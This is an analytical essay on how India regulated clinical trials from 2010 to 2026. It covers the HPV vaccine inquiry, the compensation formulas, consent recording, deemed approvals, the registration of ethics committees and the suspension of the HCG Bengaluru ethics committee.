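The Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare first asked about the HPV vaccine project on 6 April 2010, while examining a health budget. The Supreme Court had not yet begun hearing the trials case. The head of the ICMR admitted that the project had not followed the DCGI's guidelines, which require companies to test a product on adults before children. He explained that the vaccine works best when given before girls become sexually active.

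The MPs asked for an inquiry by a "premier investigating agency", but the health minister appointed three doctors instead. The MPs warned that the findings might "remain on paper only". They held their own hearings in July 2011 and May 2013 and published their report on 30 August 2013, more than three years after their first question.

Besides their findings on consent forms and deaths, the MPs concluded that the ICMR had "lent its platform to PATH in an improper and unlawful manner". Activists welcomed the report. In The BMJ's *Indian MPs criticise HPV vaccination project for ethical violations*, PATH rejected the report's findings and tone, and said the project was meant to help health authorities in four countries choose how to deliver the vaccine.

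The committee relied on the government inquiry's papers and on officials' answers and testimony. Its list of evidence includes nothing from PATH or the girls' families. Its findings about official conduct are its strongest because they rest on records and officials' own admissions. PATH had no chance to answer the committee's claims about its motives before publication, so those claims are weaker.

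Within weeks, the petitioners cited the report as new evidence in asking the Supreme Court for an investigation, and the judges asked the government to respond. The petitioners' account of the hearing states that seven girls died because of the vaccine, but the MPs had not established this and the government's inquiry had rejected it. According to Lok Sabha records, Parliament followed up with another committee report on what the government had done about the first.

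### Should judges have done this?

The Supreme Court's judges were not pharmacologists and would probably have evaluated trial protocols badly. For the most part they did not try. They asked for facts, held the government to its promises and left the scientific decisions to committees of doctors. The three tests were the exception. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta report that in May 2015 representatives of the trial industry agreed at a round table that the expert committees needed a checklist for reviewing protocols against these tests. The judges could have asked an expert body to define the criteria before imposing them.

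Roy Chaudhury and Mehta also think that some of the regulator's measures were over-zealous and discouraged research. They were not neutral, because Ranjit Roy Chaudhury had chaired the government's expert committee on trial rules, sat on the Technical Committee and headed research at a private hospital group that ran trials. But the video consent rule supports their view. The judges required video consent for five trials, and a few weeks later the DCGI required it for every trial in the country. The government narrowed the rule in 2015.

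The case did create uncertainty, though the regulator was responsible for some of it. Companies with valid permissions learned that officials would re-examine those permissions, and they could not know when the judges would finish. Spoken remarks in court alarmed people more than the written orders did. A report on Pharmaleaders TV quoted the judges as saying on 21 October that "the norms themselves are deficient", which an investor could reasonably have taken as a warning about every trial in India. The delay also hurt research unconnected to drug companies. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières told The Pharmaceutical Journal in 2015 that it had waited two years for permission to study HIV patients with tuberculosis.

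A case of this kind also depends heavily on the judges who hear it. Justice R. M. Lodha sat on the bench for every order from October 2012 to December 2013, with three different colleagues, and retired in September 2014. Both sides asked for more time on 16 December 2013, and the case had still not ended in 2026.

Despite these objections, the ministry probably would not have moved as quickly without the court. It had published a draft rule on compensation in November 2011 and drafts on trial permissions and ethics committees in July 2012, but all three were still drafts when the judges rejected the affidavit on 3 January 2013. The ministry made them law between 30 January and 8 February. The court does not deserve all the credit, because the MPs' report of May 2012 had also put pressure on the ministry. The ministry did not finalise a fourth draft in 2013, dating from January 2011, that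 would have required CROs to register.

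## 2013 to 2019: Rules on injury, compensation and consent

The ministry turned its three drafts into law within nine days in early 2013, which surprised the whole trial industry, according to Nishith Desai Associates. Gazette notification GSR 53(E) of 30 January covered injury and compensation, GSR 63(E) of 1 February set the conditions for running a trial, and GSR 72(E) of 8 February required ethics committees to register. CDSCO then added orders on consent, doctors and hospitals. Some of these rules and orders were badly drafted and some were too strict. Officials spent six years correcting them, until the 2019 Rules replaced them all.

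### Deciding what caused a death

Until 2013 the drug rules gave injured trial participants no specific right to compensation. The magazine Down To Earth noted that only the government's guidelines on good clinical practice covered compensation.

GSR 53(E) created the procedure that investigators and sponsors still follow, which consists of reports, expert advice and a DCGI order. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *Rules for Compensation in Clinical Trials Related Injury, Death Notified* (2013), the DCGI had to decide within three months of the investigator's report, and the sponsor then had 30 days to pay. A sponsor that refused to pay could lose its permission for the trial and for later ones.

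Under the 2019 Rules, the deadlines after a death are:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Investigator reports the death | 24 hours |
| Investigator and sponsor send their analyses | 14 days after learning of the death |
| Ethics committee gives its view on cause and compensation | 30 days after the investigator's report |
| Expert committee makes its recommendation | 60 days after the report |
| DCGI decides the cause and the sum | 90 days after the report |
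| Sponsor pays | 30 days after the DCGI's order |

Parliament of India records list 668 deaths during trials in 2010 and 438 in 2011, of which officials attributed 22 and 16 to the trials. Including the 436 deaths in 2012, the three years averaged about ten deaths a week for an expert committee to examine.

Health activists and industry both disliked the procedure. In Down To Earth's *Recent notifications offer no security to clinical trial participants*, activists objected that the people running a trial would still judge whether it had hurt anyone. Nishith Desai Associates complained on behalf of industry that a sponsor had no right to see the other reports, or to be heard, before the DCGI ordered it to pay.

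The activists' objection was the more serious, because the investigator, the sponsor and a committee chosen by the hospital all have some interest in finding that a death was unrelated to the trial. The expert committee was meant to correct for that, but it works largely from their reports. The 2019 Rules settled neither complaint. They give the sponsor a hearing before CDSCO punishes it for not paying, but not before the order to pay, and they give the family no part in the procedure. The reporting form has a space for post-mortem findings, but the compensation procedure does not require a post-mortem. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta later suggested letting sponsors and investigators put their case to the expert committee, but did not suggest the same for families.

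### When a failed drug counted as an injury

GSR 53(E) also listed the causes that made an injury or death the trial's responsibility. *Section 122DAB in The Drugs and Cosmetics Rules, 1945*, the copy of the rule on the legal database Indian Kanoon, marks what the ministry later changed. Most of the list was sensible, covering side effects, negligence, harm to an unborn child and injury from any procedure done for the trial. But it also included the drug's failure to have its intended effect and the use of a placebo, an inactive substance that looks like the drug and that investigators give to some participants for comparison.

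These two items made little sense, because sponsors run trials to find out whether a drug works. Suppose 300 people with advanced lung cancer join a trial. All receive the usual chemotherapy, and half also receive a new drug while the other half receive a placebo. Many in both groups will die of their cancer. Under the 2013 wording, a family from the first group could seek compensation because the drug had failed, and a family from the second could seek it because the patient had received a placebo. The sponsor might have to pay for deaths the trial did not cause, and its bill would be highest in trials for the diseases that most need new treatments.

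*Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns* (Burt, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports on a conference of 169 people in New Delhi in June 2013. It describes the provisions on failed drugs and placebos as unworkable or at odds with sound scientific method, and adds that activists found the same rules too weak. Although 56 of those present came from industry and 16 from patient and activist groups, both criticisms were fair. The rules made sponsors liable for the natural course of a disease, and they left the judgement about real injuries largely to the people responsible for the trial.

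An amendment of December 2014, GSR 889(E), narrowed both items, so a failed drug or a placebo now gives a right to compensation only if the participant did not receive standard care that was available. For example, a participant with high blood pressure who has a stroke while taking a placebo has a claim if ordinary tablets would have controlled the condition, but a participant who takes a placebo for a disease with no treatment does not.

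Roy Chaudhury and Mehta noted that the amendment did not define "standard care", which matters in India because teaching and district hospitals may treat the same illness very differently. The amendment also refers to care that the participant should have received "as per the clinical trial protocol", so if the protocol never promised standard care, a sponsor could argue that nobody withheld it. The 2019 Rules kept the phrase. An ethics committee ought to reject a protocol that omits standard care when a good treatment exists, so the participant's right to compensation may depend on how carefully the committee read the protocol.

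The amendment also limited free medical care. The 2013 rule entitled participants to treatment for as long as they needed it, whatever the cause of the injury. Read literally, it made the sponsor pay for all treatment of a hip the participant broke at home. Under the amendment, the duty ends once somebody establishes that the injury was unrelated to the trial. The sponsor still pays while the question is open, which is right because a patient cannot wait three months for a finding before going to hospital.

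These corrections took nearly two years to make and may have taken longer to apply. In a message to an online group, *New Rules on Compensation_Rule 122 DAB_6th Amendment*, Wadhwani (2015) gave 12 June 2015 as the date the amendment took effect.

### A formula for a death

GSR 53(E) created a right to compensation but set no amount. Dey's Business Standard article, *No compensation quantum in clinical trial rules*, reported this as one of the activists' main complaints. The rules did change the consent form to record each participant's qualifications, occupation and annual income, which suggests that officials were considering tying payment to earnings. Dey also reported that the rules set no time for payment, but Nishith Desai Associates' summary includes the 30-day limit.

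An earlier draft formula for compensation, which Down To Earth criticised, left the investigator to set one of the factors and did not explain who would measure a participant's disability. An investigator paid by the sponsor could therefore have reduced what the sponsor owed.

The expert committee on deaths wrote a new formula. Nishith Desai Associates' *Additional Compliances for Clinical Trials Prescribed* (2013) reported its publication at the beginning of December, ten months after the right came into force. In an answer published by the Parliament of India, Azad, the health minister, explained that it used a base amount, the participant's age and a risk factor. The Seventh Schedule of the 2019 Rules gives it as:

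**Compensation = (B × F × R) ÷ 99.37**

B is the base amount, 8 lakh (800,000) rupees, or a little over $8,000. F is the age factor, taken from a table in India's law on compensation for injured workers. It falls from 228.54 for a participant aged 16 or under to 99.37 for one aged 65 or over. R is the risk factor, which runs from 0.5 to 4 depending on how ill the participant was when they joined the trial.

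Take a woman of 40 with a heart condition that put her at moderate risk when she joined. Her age factor is 184.17 and her risk factor is 2. Multiplying 800,000 by 184.17 gives 147,336,000, and doubling that gives 294,672,000. Dividing by 99.37 gives 2,965,402 rupees, a little over $30,000. For other participants of the same age, the formula gives:

| Condition on joining the trial | Risk factor | Payment at age 40 (rupees, rounded) |
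|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill, expected to live no more than 6 months | 0.5 | 741,000 |
| High risk, expected to live 6 to 24 months | 1 | 1,483,000 |
| Moderate risk | 2 | 2,965,000 |
| Mild risk | 3 | 4,448,000 |
| Healthy volunteer, or no risk | 4 | 5,931,000 |

If a patient had at least a 90% chance of dying within 30 days anyway, the family receives a fixed 200,000 rupees.

The divisor is the age factor for a participant aged 65 or over. At that age the two cancel out, and the payment is the base amount multiplied by the risk factor.

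The final formula does not include income, so the family of a farm labourer receives as much as the family of an engineer of the same age and health. This was a good choice because trials had often recruited poor patients, and sponsors would have paid the least for harming the poorest participants if compensation had been based on wages.

The weak point is the risk factor. The schedule defines terminal illness and high risk by expected survival, but gives no such test for "moderate" and "mild". Rating a 40-year-old participant as moderate rather than mild risk lowers the payment by almost 1.5 million rupees. The DCGI makes the final decision, with advice from the ethics committee and the expert committee, but all three depend on the investigator's notes about how ill the participant was at the start of the trial.

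Rules for other injuries took longer. In spring 2014, CDSCO (2014) published a committee's proposal and allowed 15 days for comments, and an order of December 2014 recommended the final formulae. Compensation for permanent disability is 90% of the amount the family would have received for a death, multiplied by the percentage of disability. If the woman in the example survived with a 40% disability, she would receive about 1,068,000 rupees. For an injury that heals, the payment is twice the daily minimum wage of an unskilled worker in Delhi for each day in hospital. Participants who earn more than that can lose money by being injured, but those with no paid job are still compensated.

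Roy Chaudhury and Mehta thought this level of detail was unusual, because other countries generally state a broad duty to compensate and let industry decide the amounts. A fixed formula cannot reflect a particular family's losses, but it means the family does not have to negotiate with a drug company.

### Conditions and inspections

The Drugs Technical Advisory Board's *60th DTAB held on 10 10 2011* (2011) records why the ministry needed GSR 63(E). The board, which advises the government on drug rules, heard in October 2011 that trial permissions carried no specific conditions and that there was no provision for inspecting sponsors, CROs or trial sites. CDSCO had inspected the Bhopal hospital the year before, but a sponsor that refused to admit the inspectors would apparently have broken no condition of its permission.

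GSR 63(E) added a rule, 122DAC, to fill the gap. A sponsor now had to follow the approved protocol and the trial rules as a condition of its permission, and to open its premises and trial sites to CDSCO's officers, who could bring state drug inspectors with them.

In January 2014 the Drugs Technical Advisory Board considered making the state inspectors' presence compulsory by changing "may" to "shall" (*66th DTAB held on 16 01 2014*, 2014). The case for the change was that states have staff much nearer the hospitals. But state drug inspectors mostly check factories and pharmacies, and if both agencies had to attend, the absence of one could have held up the other. The 2019 Rules still use "may".

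The 2019 Rules also require sponsors to supply information regularly, so the DCGI does not have to write to them after the event, as he did in 2011. A sponsor must enter the trial in the national registry before enrolling the first participant, then report enrolment at least every quarter and the trial's status every six months. If it stops the trial early, it must explain why within 30 working days.

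CDSCO must let a sponsor explain itself before punishing it, and the sponsor can appeal to the central government within 60 working days. The rule on penalties does not include a fine. Cancellation is a severe penalty for a company with one trial in India. For breaches that deserve something between a warning and cancellation, CDSCO has little available except a short suspension.

### Recording consent

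In June 2013 the ministry published a draft rule requiring the consent process to be recorded for all participants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Indian Ministry of Health and Family Welfare Amends Informed Consent Rules*. The consent forms from Khammam and the disputed testimony from Bhopal had shown that a signature is weak evidence of informed consent. A recording would at least show whether anyone had explained the trial, and in what language.

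On 19 November 2013, before the draft became law and a month after the Supreme Court dealt with the five newer global trials, the DCGI ordered investigators to record consent. *India Requires Audio-Visual Record of Clinical Trial Subject Consent* (Gaffney, 2013) described an order covering only those five trials, but Nishith Desai Associates and the government, in its account to the Parliament of India, described one covering new participants in every trial in the country. The DCGI may have issued two orders. The wider requirement certainly applied, because the industry protested against it and the ministry later had to cut it back.

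The investigator had to film the explanation and the participant's understanding of it, while keeping the participant's identity confidential. This was hard with people who had HIV or leprosy, who might reasonably fear the consequences if the film got out. Filming also added work in low-risk trials, such as a comparison of two familiar tablets in educated adults, where there was little reason to doubt consent.

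On 31 July 2015 the ministry limited mandatory audio-video recording of consent to vulnerable participants in trials of new chemical or molecular entities, and accepted audio recordings alone in trials of HIV and leprosy drugs. The 2019 Rules kept this version.

The amendment narrowed a rule that had covered too many trials, but it fell short of what the government's expert committee had recommended, although Roy Chaudhury and Mehta wrote that it brought the rule into line. The committee had wanted recordings for vulnerable people in general, and for participants who were willing to join but did not want to sign. The amendment covers vulnerable people only if the drug's active substance is new. The HPV vaccine project was one of the scandals that had prompted the rule, and the girls in it were vulnerable, but both vaccines were already on sale in India. Had the 2015 rule been in force in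 2009, it would not have required anyone to film the hostel wardens signing for them.

### Three trials and fifty beds

On 3 July 2014 CDSCO issued a batch of orders. One stopped any investigator from running more than three trials at a time (Zornoza, 2014, *India's CDSCO Releases New Clinical Trial Guidelines*). CDSCO also barred trials at hospitals with fewer than 50 beds.

The limit on investigators responded to a real concern. The six Indore doctors had run nearly 13 trials each alongside their public work, and a doctor with that many may not have time to explain each one properly or notice when a participant falls ill. But the number of trials is a poor measure of workload. Three trials of a new cancer drug could overwhelm a doctor who could easily manage six that only required a yearly blood test. The minimum number of beds was a similarly rough guide to whether a hospital could handle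 an emergency, and it ruled out small specialist clinics, including some that might have been well equipped for the trial.

CDSCO dropped the three-trial limit and relaxed the bed requirement on 2 August 2016, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *India relaxes rules on clinical investigators and trial sites* (2016). Some months earlier, Roy Chaudhury and Mehta had described both as lifted, probably because officials had already agreed on the change. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, traced the change to meetings in August and October 2015. The circular on investigators let each ethics committee decide how many trials a doctor could take on, after considering the trials' risk and complexity. The committees also began deciding whether a small hospital was suitable.

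Critics told Scroll.in that the circulars undid protections won through the Supreme Court and gave great power to committees that had often failed to control trials. The criticism was partly unfair, since a decision by a committee that knows the doctor and the protocol can be better than a fixed number. But CDSCO could have kept the number as a threshold and required committees to give the regulator their reasons for allowing more. Instead it left the whole decision to committees whose members the hospital appoints, and a hospital that earns money from trials has little reason to want a busy investigator to slow down.

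### The Roy Chaudhury committee

Many of these corrections followed the advice of one group. In 2013, after the MPs' report on CDSCO, the ministry appointed an expert committee under the pharmacologist Ranjit Roy Chaudhury to review how India approved drugs and trials. The fullest comparison of its proposals with what the government did is by Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, and so by the committee's own chair. They were generous to CDSCO. Their account of the orders is specific enough to check, however, and it shows that the government adopted much of the report in a changed form:

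| The committee's proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Replace 12 advisory committees with one technical committee, helped by experts from a national roster | Kept the 12 under a new name, chose members from a pool, and kept a technical committee above them |
| Accredit investigators, hospitals and ethics committees | Asked the Quality Council of India to develop standards, without a legal duty to meet them |
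| Pay no compensation just because a drug fails | Adopted in December 2014, with the exception for missing standard care |
| Make sponsors pay for care until a medical problem is resolved | Adopted until someone shows that the problem is unrelated |
| Make sponsors provide care for other illnesses during a trial | Adopted by order in July 2014, without a clear limit |
| Record the consent of vulnerable people | Required recording for everyone, then for fewer people than the committee had proposed |
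| Set deadlines for decisions on applications | Set a six-month target, followed by legal deadlines in 2019 |

The change to the advisory committees mattered most for a problem MPs had found in 2012, that companies appeared to have collected or even drafted their experts' letters. BioSpectrum India reported that one of the July 2014 orders renamed the committees Subject Expert Committees. CDSCO approved 25 panels of specialists, and the members for each meeting were to be drawn at random from the pool. A random draw stops a company from choosing its own referees, but it doesn't remove ties that a specialist already has with the company.

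Roy Chaudhury and Mehta reported that the new committees had cleared the entire backlog of applications. Under the old arrangement, an application could stall because a committee had not met for over a year or because one or two members were absent. But companies were submitting fewer applications while the backlog was being cleared, and Roy Chaudhury and Mehta wondered whether the speed would last once numbers recovered. They also wanted the committees to decide more consistently. In August 2015, applications for new chemical entities still went on to the Technical Committee, and CDSCO's *Minutes of 28th Meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) still cited the Supreme Court's order of January 2013 as the reason for that committee's work.

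The accreditation proposal went furthest beyond what the government was ready to do. Registration shows a body has sent in the right documents, while accreditation would have required somebody to examine the quality of its work. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta thought accreditation would have no force until the law barred unaccredited hospitals and investigators from running trials.

### The 2019 Rules

By 2018 sponsors had to piece together their obligations from the old drug rules, several gazette notifications, and CDSCO's circulars and office orders, as the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy (2018), a Delhi think tank, pointed out in its comments on the government's proposed replacement rules. Office orders are easy to issue and withdraw, as the three-trial limit had shown. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Draft CT Rules sent for Publication* (2018) combined these requirements in one document,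 and the public had 45 days to comment. The Supreme Court had urged the government to finish quickly. The final 2019 Rules came into force on 19 March 2019, except for a chapter on ethics committees for other health research, which followed in September.

Most of the 2019 Rules consolidated existing requirements. One useful addition requires sponsors to keep supplying a trial drug free after the trial ends to patients who benefit from it, if the investigator recommends it, the ethics committee agrees and no other treatment exists. The patient must accept in writing that the sponsor is not liable for what happens afterwards.

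The 2019 Rules made a larger change to the regulator's deadlines, replacing CDSCO's six-month target with legal limits of 90 working days (about 18 weeks), or 30 working days for drugs discovered in India or developed there for manufacture and sale in the country. At first, only sponsors of these Indian drugs could treat silence past the deadline as permission for a trial, and they just had to notify the DCGI on a form before starting.

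This arrangement, known as deemed approval, gives an overstretched regulator a strong reason to reply to applications on time. It also protects small Indian companies, which may run out of money while they wait. But it applied at first to drugs discovered in India, which arguably needed the most scrutiny. A foreign drug generally came with phase I results from abroad, and often another regulator had already examined it. A drug discovered in India may never have been tested in humans, and CDSCO may be the first regulator to see the data. Yet the 2019 Rules gave the DCGI only a third as long to examine it as a foreign drug.

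Two safeguards limit the danger. Any communication from the DCGI within the period, such as a letter listing gaps in the application, prevents automatic approval. A trial also cannot begin without an ethics committee's consent, although after an automatic approval a hospital's own committee may be the only body to have examined the protocol before the first volunteer takes the drug.

In October 2022 the government extended deemed approval after 90 working days to all trial applications, through an amendment listed on CDSCO's *New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019* page. Sponsors of these trials notify the DCGI on a new form, CT-06A, but through careless drafting the rules on inspecting sites and punishing sponsors still referred only to the two older forms. A court would probably treat this as a slip, since a deemed permission is valid "for all purposes" and every permission carries a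 duty to admit inspectors, but a sponsor's lawyer could use the gap to cause delay.

Under the 2019 Rules, the DCGI's silence can also reduce oversight of academic research. Doctors who test a new use for an approved drug, without any commercial purpose, need only an ethics committee's approval. If the committee doubts whether a study is really academic, it must ask the DCGI, and if he does not reply within 30 working days, the study is presumed to need no permission from him. The HPV project had raised a similar question, when PATH and the DCGI disagreed over whether the vaccinations were a clinical trial at all.

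The government was less willing to set a default in favour of participants. An interim compensation clause in the 2018 draft would have required sponsors to pay 60% of the compensation for a death or permanent disability based on the ethics committee's opinion, without waiting for the DCGI's final decision. This would have helped families who had lost an earner and could not wait months for money. The objection was that if the DCGI later found the trial blameless, the sponsor would have to write off the payment or pursue a bereaved family for it. A smaller advance, or a public fund that sponsors paid into, would have reduced that problem, but the ministry dropped the clause.

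Under the final rules, the DCGI must issue an order within 90 days of the report of a death, and the sponsor then has 30 days to pay the family. If the order is late, the rules give the family nothing until the DCGI decides, whereas a sponsor may go ahead with a trial if the DCGI misses the deadline on its application.

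## 2013 to 2026: Registering ethics committees

By 2019 the trial rules left many decisions to ethics committees, including how many trials a doctor could run at once. But the government had only begun checking the committees in February 2013, and it mostly checked their documents.

### Committees before 2013

Committee approval had been compulsory since 2005, but committees did not have to register. *Quality of independent review board/ethics committee oversight in clinical trials in India* (Pandiya, 2011) noted that the DCGI planned to inspect trial sites but not committees.

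The evidence on the quality of ethics committees is weak, but all of it suggests low quality. In 2003 the ICMR sent a 20-point questionnaire to 1,200 institutions, and 223 replied. Many of these had no committee, or one with too few members from outside medicine. Institutions with a bad committee had less reason to reply, so the true situation was probably worse.

The best-known estimate, from a 2008 report in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, is that India had fewer than 40 properly constituted and functioning ethics committees. *Strengthening ethics in clinical research* (Pandey, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2011) repeated the estimate without explaining how anyone had counted the committees. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta later put the number of trial centres at about a thousand, so even if India had several times more than 40 sound committees, most centres probably relied on a defective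 one. But a committee could be improperly constituted merely because it lacked a lay member, so we cannot tell from the estimate how many defective committees approved trials they should have stopped.

Pandey and colleagues had better evidence from their own work at the national trial registry, where staff checked the approval letter for each trial. In some cases the trial's principal investigator was also the committee's member secretary and had signed the approval. They suggested that ignorance of the rules might explain this. They also found an investigator involved in 25 trials, and committees that approved trials in distant cities where they might not know the local conditions.

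Pandiya worked on research quality at the Indian arm of the drug company Eli Lilly, so she saw committees from a sponsor's side. She wrote that most committees, short of time, money and staff, reviewed the protocol at the start and did little afterwards. Lay members rarely spoke in front of senior doctors. Sponsors trained their investigators but not committee members, because paying to train them might look like buying influence, and few committees could afford to pay for training. She also cited a Pune study that found members were senior and highly educated but had a weak grasp of ethical principles.

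In June 2011, the DCGI suspended the approval of Axis Clinicals, a Hyderabad firm that gave an anti-cancer drug to poor women without their informed consent, according to *Private firm suspended for conducting clinical trials on poor women* (Matharu, 2011). The DCGI's inspectors also faulted the independence of the ethics committee, but the committee had no registration to revoke.

### What GSR 72(E) required

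GSR 72(E) of 8 February 2013 barred ethics committees from approving a trial protocol without first registering with the DCGI. Indian Kanoon's *Section 122DD in The Drugs and Cosmetics Rules, 1945* reproduces the rule it added. Committees that had already approved trials had 45 days to register. A registered committee had to review each trial at intervals, give its opinion on serious adverse events, and let CDSCO's officers enter its premises and read its records. If a committee broke these conditions, the DCGI could suspend or cancel its registration after hearing its explanation, and the committee then had 90 days to appeal to the central government.

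At least five members had to be present to approve a protocol, according to Gaffney (2013), in *India's Health Ministry Releases New Clinical Trials Requirements*. The 2019 Rules later tightened several of the requirements but loosened others:

| | GSR 72(E), 2013 | 2019 Rules, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Members from outside the institution | At least one | At least half |
| Training | Committee submits its policy | Members who do not complete the required training lose their seats |
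| Conflicts of interest | Committee submits its policy | Every member also signs a declaration |
| Length of registration | Three years | Five years |
| If CDSCO does not reply | No registration | Automatic registration after 45 working days |

The checklist in CDSCO's *System for the Pre-Screening of the Applications for Registration of Ethics Committee* required a committee registering in 2013 to submit its members' names, qualifications and links to the institution, its quorum, and its written procedures for reviewing trials, protecting vulnerable people and handling conflicts of interest. Existing committees also had to describe their past meetings and their reviews of serious adverse events. The chair and member secretary signed an undertaking to follow the rules. CDSCO's officers checked that applications were complete and refused any without an index and page numbers. CDSCO introduced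 this screening on 25 February, which left existing committees four weeks to comply.

The checklist could show that a committee existed, who sat on it and what procedures it had adopted. This was real progress, because nobody knew how many committees India had. CDSCO gave one committee registered in 2021 the number 1565, so if it numbers committees in order, it has probably registered well over a thousand.

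CDSCO could not tell from the checklist whether committee members read the protocols, understood them or felt free to reject them. *Are trial participants adequately safeguarded by the ethics committees* (Thakkar and Billa, 2014) gives an example of the judgements committees have to make. In a trial of cervical cancer screening in India, researchers offered screening to two groups of women but not to a third, because Indian hospitals did not routinely provide it. In the third group, 250 women died of cervical cancer. Thakkar and Billa think the ethics committee should have objected. The researchers could reply that those women would not have been screened outside the trial either. Committees with identical paperwork could reach opposite conclusions, and one that never discussed the question would have looked the same to CDSCO.

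Renewal adds little scrutiny. Under the 2019 Rules, a committee whose details have not changed certifies this and need not resubmit its documents. CDSCO considers an inspection report if there is one, so it can renew a committee's registration without an inspector ever having visited.

Automatic registration weakened even the check on documents. A committee that hears nothing from CDSCO for 45 working days only has to notify it on Form CT-02A before starting work. The five-year limit covers registrations granted on Form CT-02, so on a literal reading an automatic registration never expires. Trial applications can also succeed by default, so a trial could go ahead without CDSCO having examined either the trial or the committee that approved it. CDSCO would have to miss two deadlines, but the rules relied on committees in the first place because the regulator was overstretched.

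### Independent committees

CDSCO at first registered only hospital committees under the new rule, which left out independent committees, those that belong to no hospital. In March 2013 the health ministry's Apex Committee also recommended that independent committees be given 60 days to stop reviewing bioequivalence studies, which test whether the body absorbs a copy of a drug in the same way as the original. By 2014, according to Thakkar and Billa, independent committees could review bioequivalence studies but not clinical trials.

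These restrictions addressed a reasonable concern, since a committee with no hospital of its own may know little about the trial site and may depend on the companies that bring it work. But a hospital committee also belongs to an institution that earns money from trials.

### Training and accreditation

Training addressed committee members' weak understanding, which registration could not detect. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta reported in 2016 that over 800 committee members had attended courses. The Clinical Development Services Agency, a government body for biotechnology research, ran some of the courses. A consortium of two leading medical colleges and the Forum for Ethics Review Committees in India ran the rest. If every committee had only the minimum of seven members, 800 people would fill about 114 committees, or roughly one for every nine trial centres. The figure also measures attendance,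 not understanding, which the Pune study had found to be weak even among well-qualified people.

Accreditation by outside assessors, which the Roy Chaudhury committee had proposed, would have gone further. The Quality Council of India planned to start with ethics committees. Thakkar and Billa wanted accreditation to be compulsory. They also suggested that members score each protocol from 1 to 5 on matters such as consent and compensation, instead of voting. Scores would at least leave a record that an assessor could compare with the protocol, though the same members would still be judging it.

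Accreditation stayed voluntary, so a hospital whose committee did not seek it could go on running trials. Committees that expect to pass are the most likely to volunteer. An assessor who reads a sample of protocols and minutes and sits in on a meeting costs far more than a clerk with a checklist, and India had about a thousand centres to cover. But the government could have started by requiring accreditation for committees that handle many trials or trials of drugs not previously tested in humans. Officials who register AI evaluators on their documents alone would face the same limit.

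It is hard to know whether committees improved after 2013. Paramasivan, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*, reviewed 80 studies from India published up to November 2019. Only eight focused on ethics committee members as a group. Of the 53 studies that gave the date of their data, 17 collected it in or after 2013, so most of these studies describe the old system.

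### Separate committees for other research

Until 2019 the rules mainly covered research on new drugs. A surgeon comparing two operations or a psychologist testing a therapy was not running a "clinical trial" under Indian law, even when the stakes for patients were high. The 2019 Rules were the first to regulate this work, which they call biomedical and health research, as Paramasivan and colleagues explain.

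Ethics committees for biomedical and health research register with the Department of Health Research instead of CDSCO, and they follow the ICMR's national ethical guidelines. A hospital that also runs drug trials needs both registrations. The division spared CDSCO from supervising every medical college that runs surveys or studies old blood samples. It also means that the office overseeing a committee depends more on the type of product than on the danger to the patient. A risky new operation can fall under the Department of Health Research, while a low-risk study of a new tablet falls under CDSCO.

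The Department's procedure is also more lenient at the start. Under the CDSCO text of the 2019 Rules, a committee receives provisional registration for two years when it applies, and the Department then examines its documents before granting final registration. A committee can therefore review research before the Department has checked its membership.

On 3 February 2026 the Gazette of India (2026) published a draft amendment, GSR 98(E), that would abolish the provisional stage. The Department would examine the documents, then grant final registration or refuse it with written reasons. The public had 30 days to comment. The draft would not affect committees for drug trials.

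The change would end the period in which committees can work before the Department has checked them. But the Department could have used the two years of provisional registration to look at a committee's minutes and decisions before making its registration final. Under the draft, final registration would depend on documents written before the committee had reviewed anything. The draft also sets no deadline for the Department and does not explain what happens to committees that are already provisionally registered.

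The ministry appears not to have finalised the draft by December 2026. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Synapse Newsletter Jan to March 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, lists two final amendments to the 2019 Rules in that quarter, but they concerned laboratory testing and bioequivalence studies.

### The HCG committee in Bengaluru

HealthCare Global Enterprises (HCG) is one of India's largest chains of cancer hospitals. The ethics committee at its 250-bed hospital in Bengaluru had an outside chairman, the retired judge P. Krishna Bhat, who warned the management about conflicts of interest, risks to patients and breaches of the rules. All the members resigned between 13 and 17 June 2025, and on 29 June the news site South First published the warnings in *Red flag raised over clinical trials at HCG* (2025). Deccan Herald's *Health Care Global Enterprises Limited denies allegations of unfair trials*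 reported the company's reply that it ran its trials transparently and put patients' safety first.

Inspectors from CDSCO and the state arrived on 3 July. Two weeks later the DCGI sent the committee a notice to explain itself. It heard the committee in person in September and suspended its registration for 24 months on 12 June 2026. According to Roy's summary of the order in *CDSCO Suspends HCG Ethics Committee for 2 Years* (2026), CDSCO found that the committee had never reported nine injuries or illnesses to it, five of which ended in death, and had reported five more between about two and ten months late. South First's *CDSCO suspends HCG Hospital's Ethics Committee for 24 months* (2026) appears to describe two of the nine as reported 15 and 18 months late, which would still be far outside the committee's deadlines.

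The missing reports may have cost families money. The committee had recommended compensation for three deaths, totalling about 28 lakh rupees (roughly $30,000), but inspectors found no evidence that anyone had paid. CDSCO listed two of the three deaths as unreported. Without a report, the DCGI could not have ordered the sponsor to pay.

A senior doctor on the committee was also the principal investigator in at least two of the trials it reviewed, but he signed declarations that he had no conflict of interest. At one meeting the committee reviewed two of his trials, and he stepped aside for only one. Inspectors found two different sets of minutes for that meeting. Fourteen years earlier, the registry's staff had found investigators approving their own trials, but by now there were rules against it. The committee also had its own written procedure on conflicts, in force since August 2023, so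 it would have met a checklist requirement to have one.

The 2019 Rules are also badly drafted on this point. One clause bars a member with a conflict of interest from overseeing the trial in any way, and the next lets such a member "voluntarily withdraw" from the meeting. CDSCO cited both clauses against the doctor, but the word "voluntarily" could lead members to think they may stay.

The hospital's records also show how one committee used the discretion it gained in 2016, when CDSCO dropped its limit of three trials per investigator. One doctor was principal investigator in 42 of the hospital's 99 current trials and a co-investigator in 13 more. Inspectors thought the site had too few staff to follow up patients and keep records. In one trial, investigators gave a 37-year-old woman a cancer drug almost a day before her laboratory results arrived, and they did the same in later rounds of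 treatment and with other participants. A committee member who compared the dosing dates with the laboratory reports would have noticed the early dosing.

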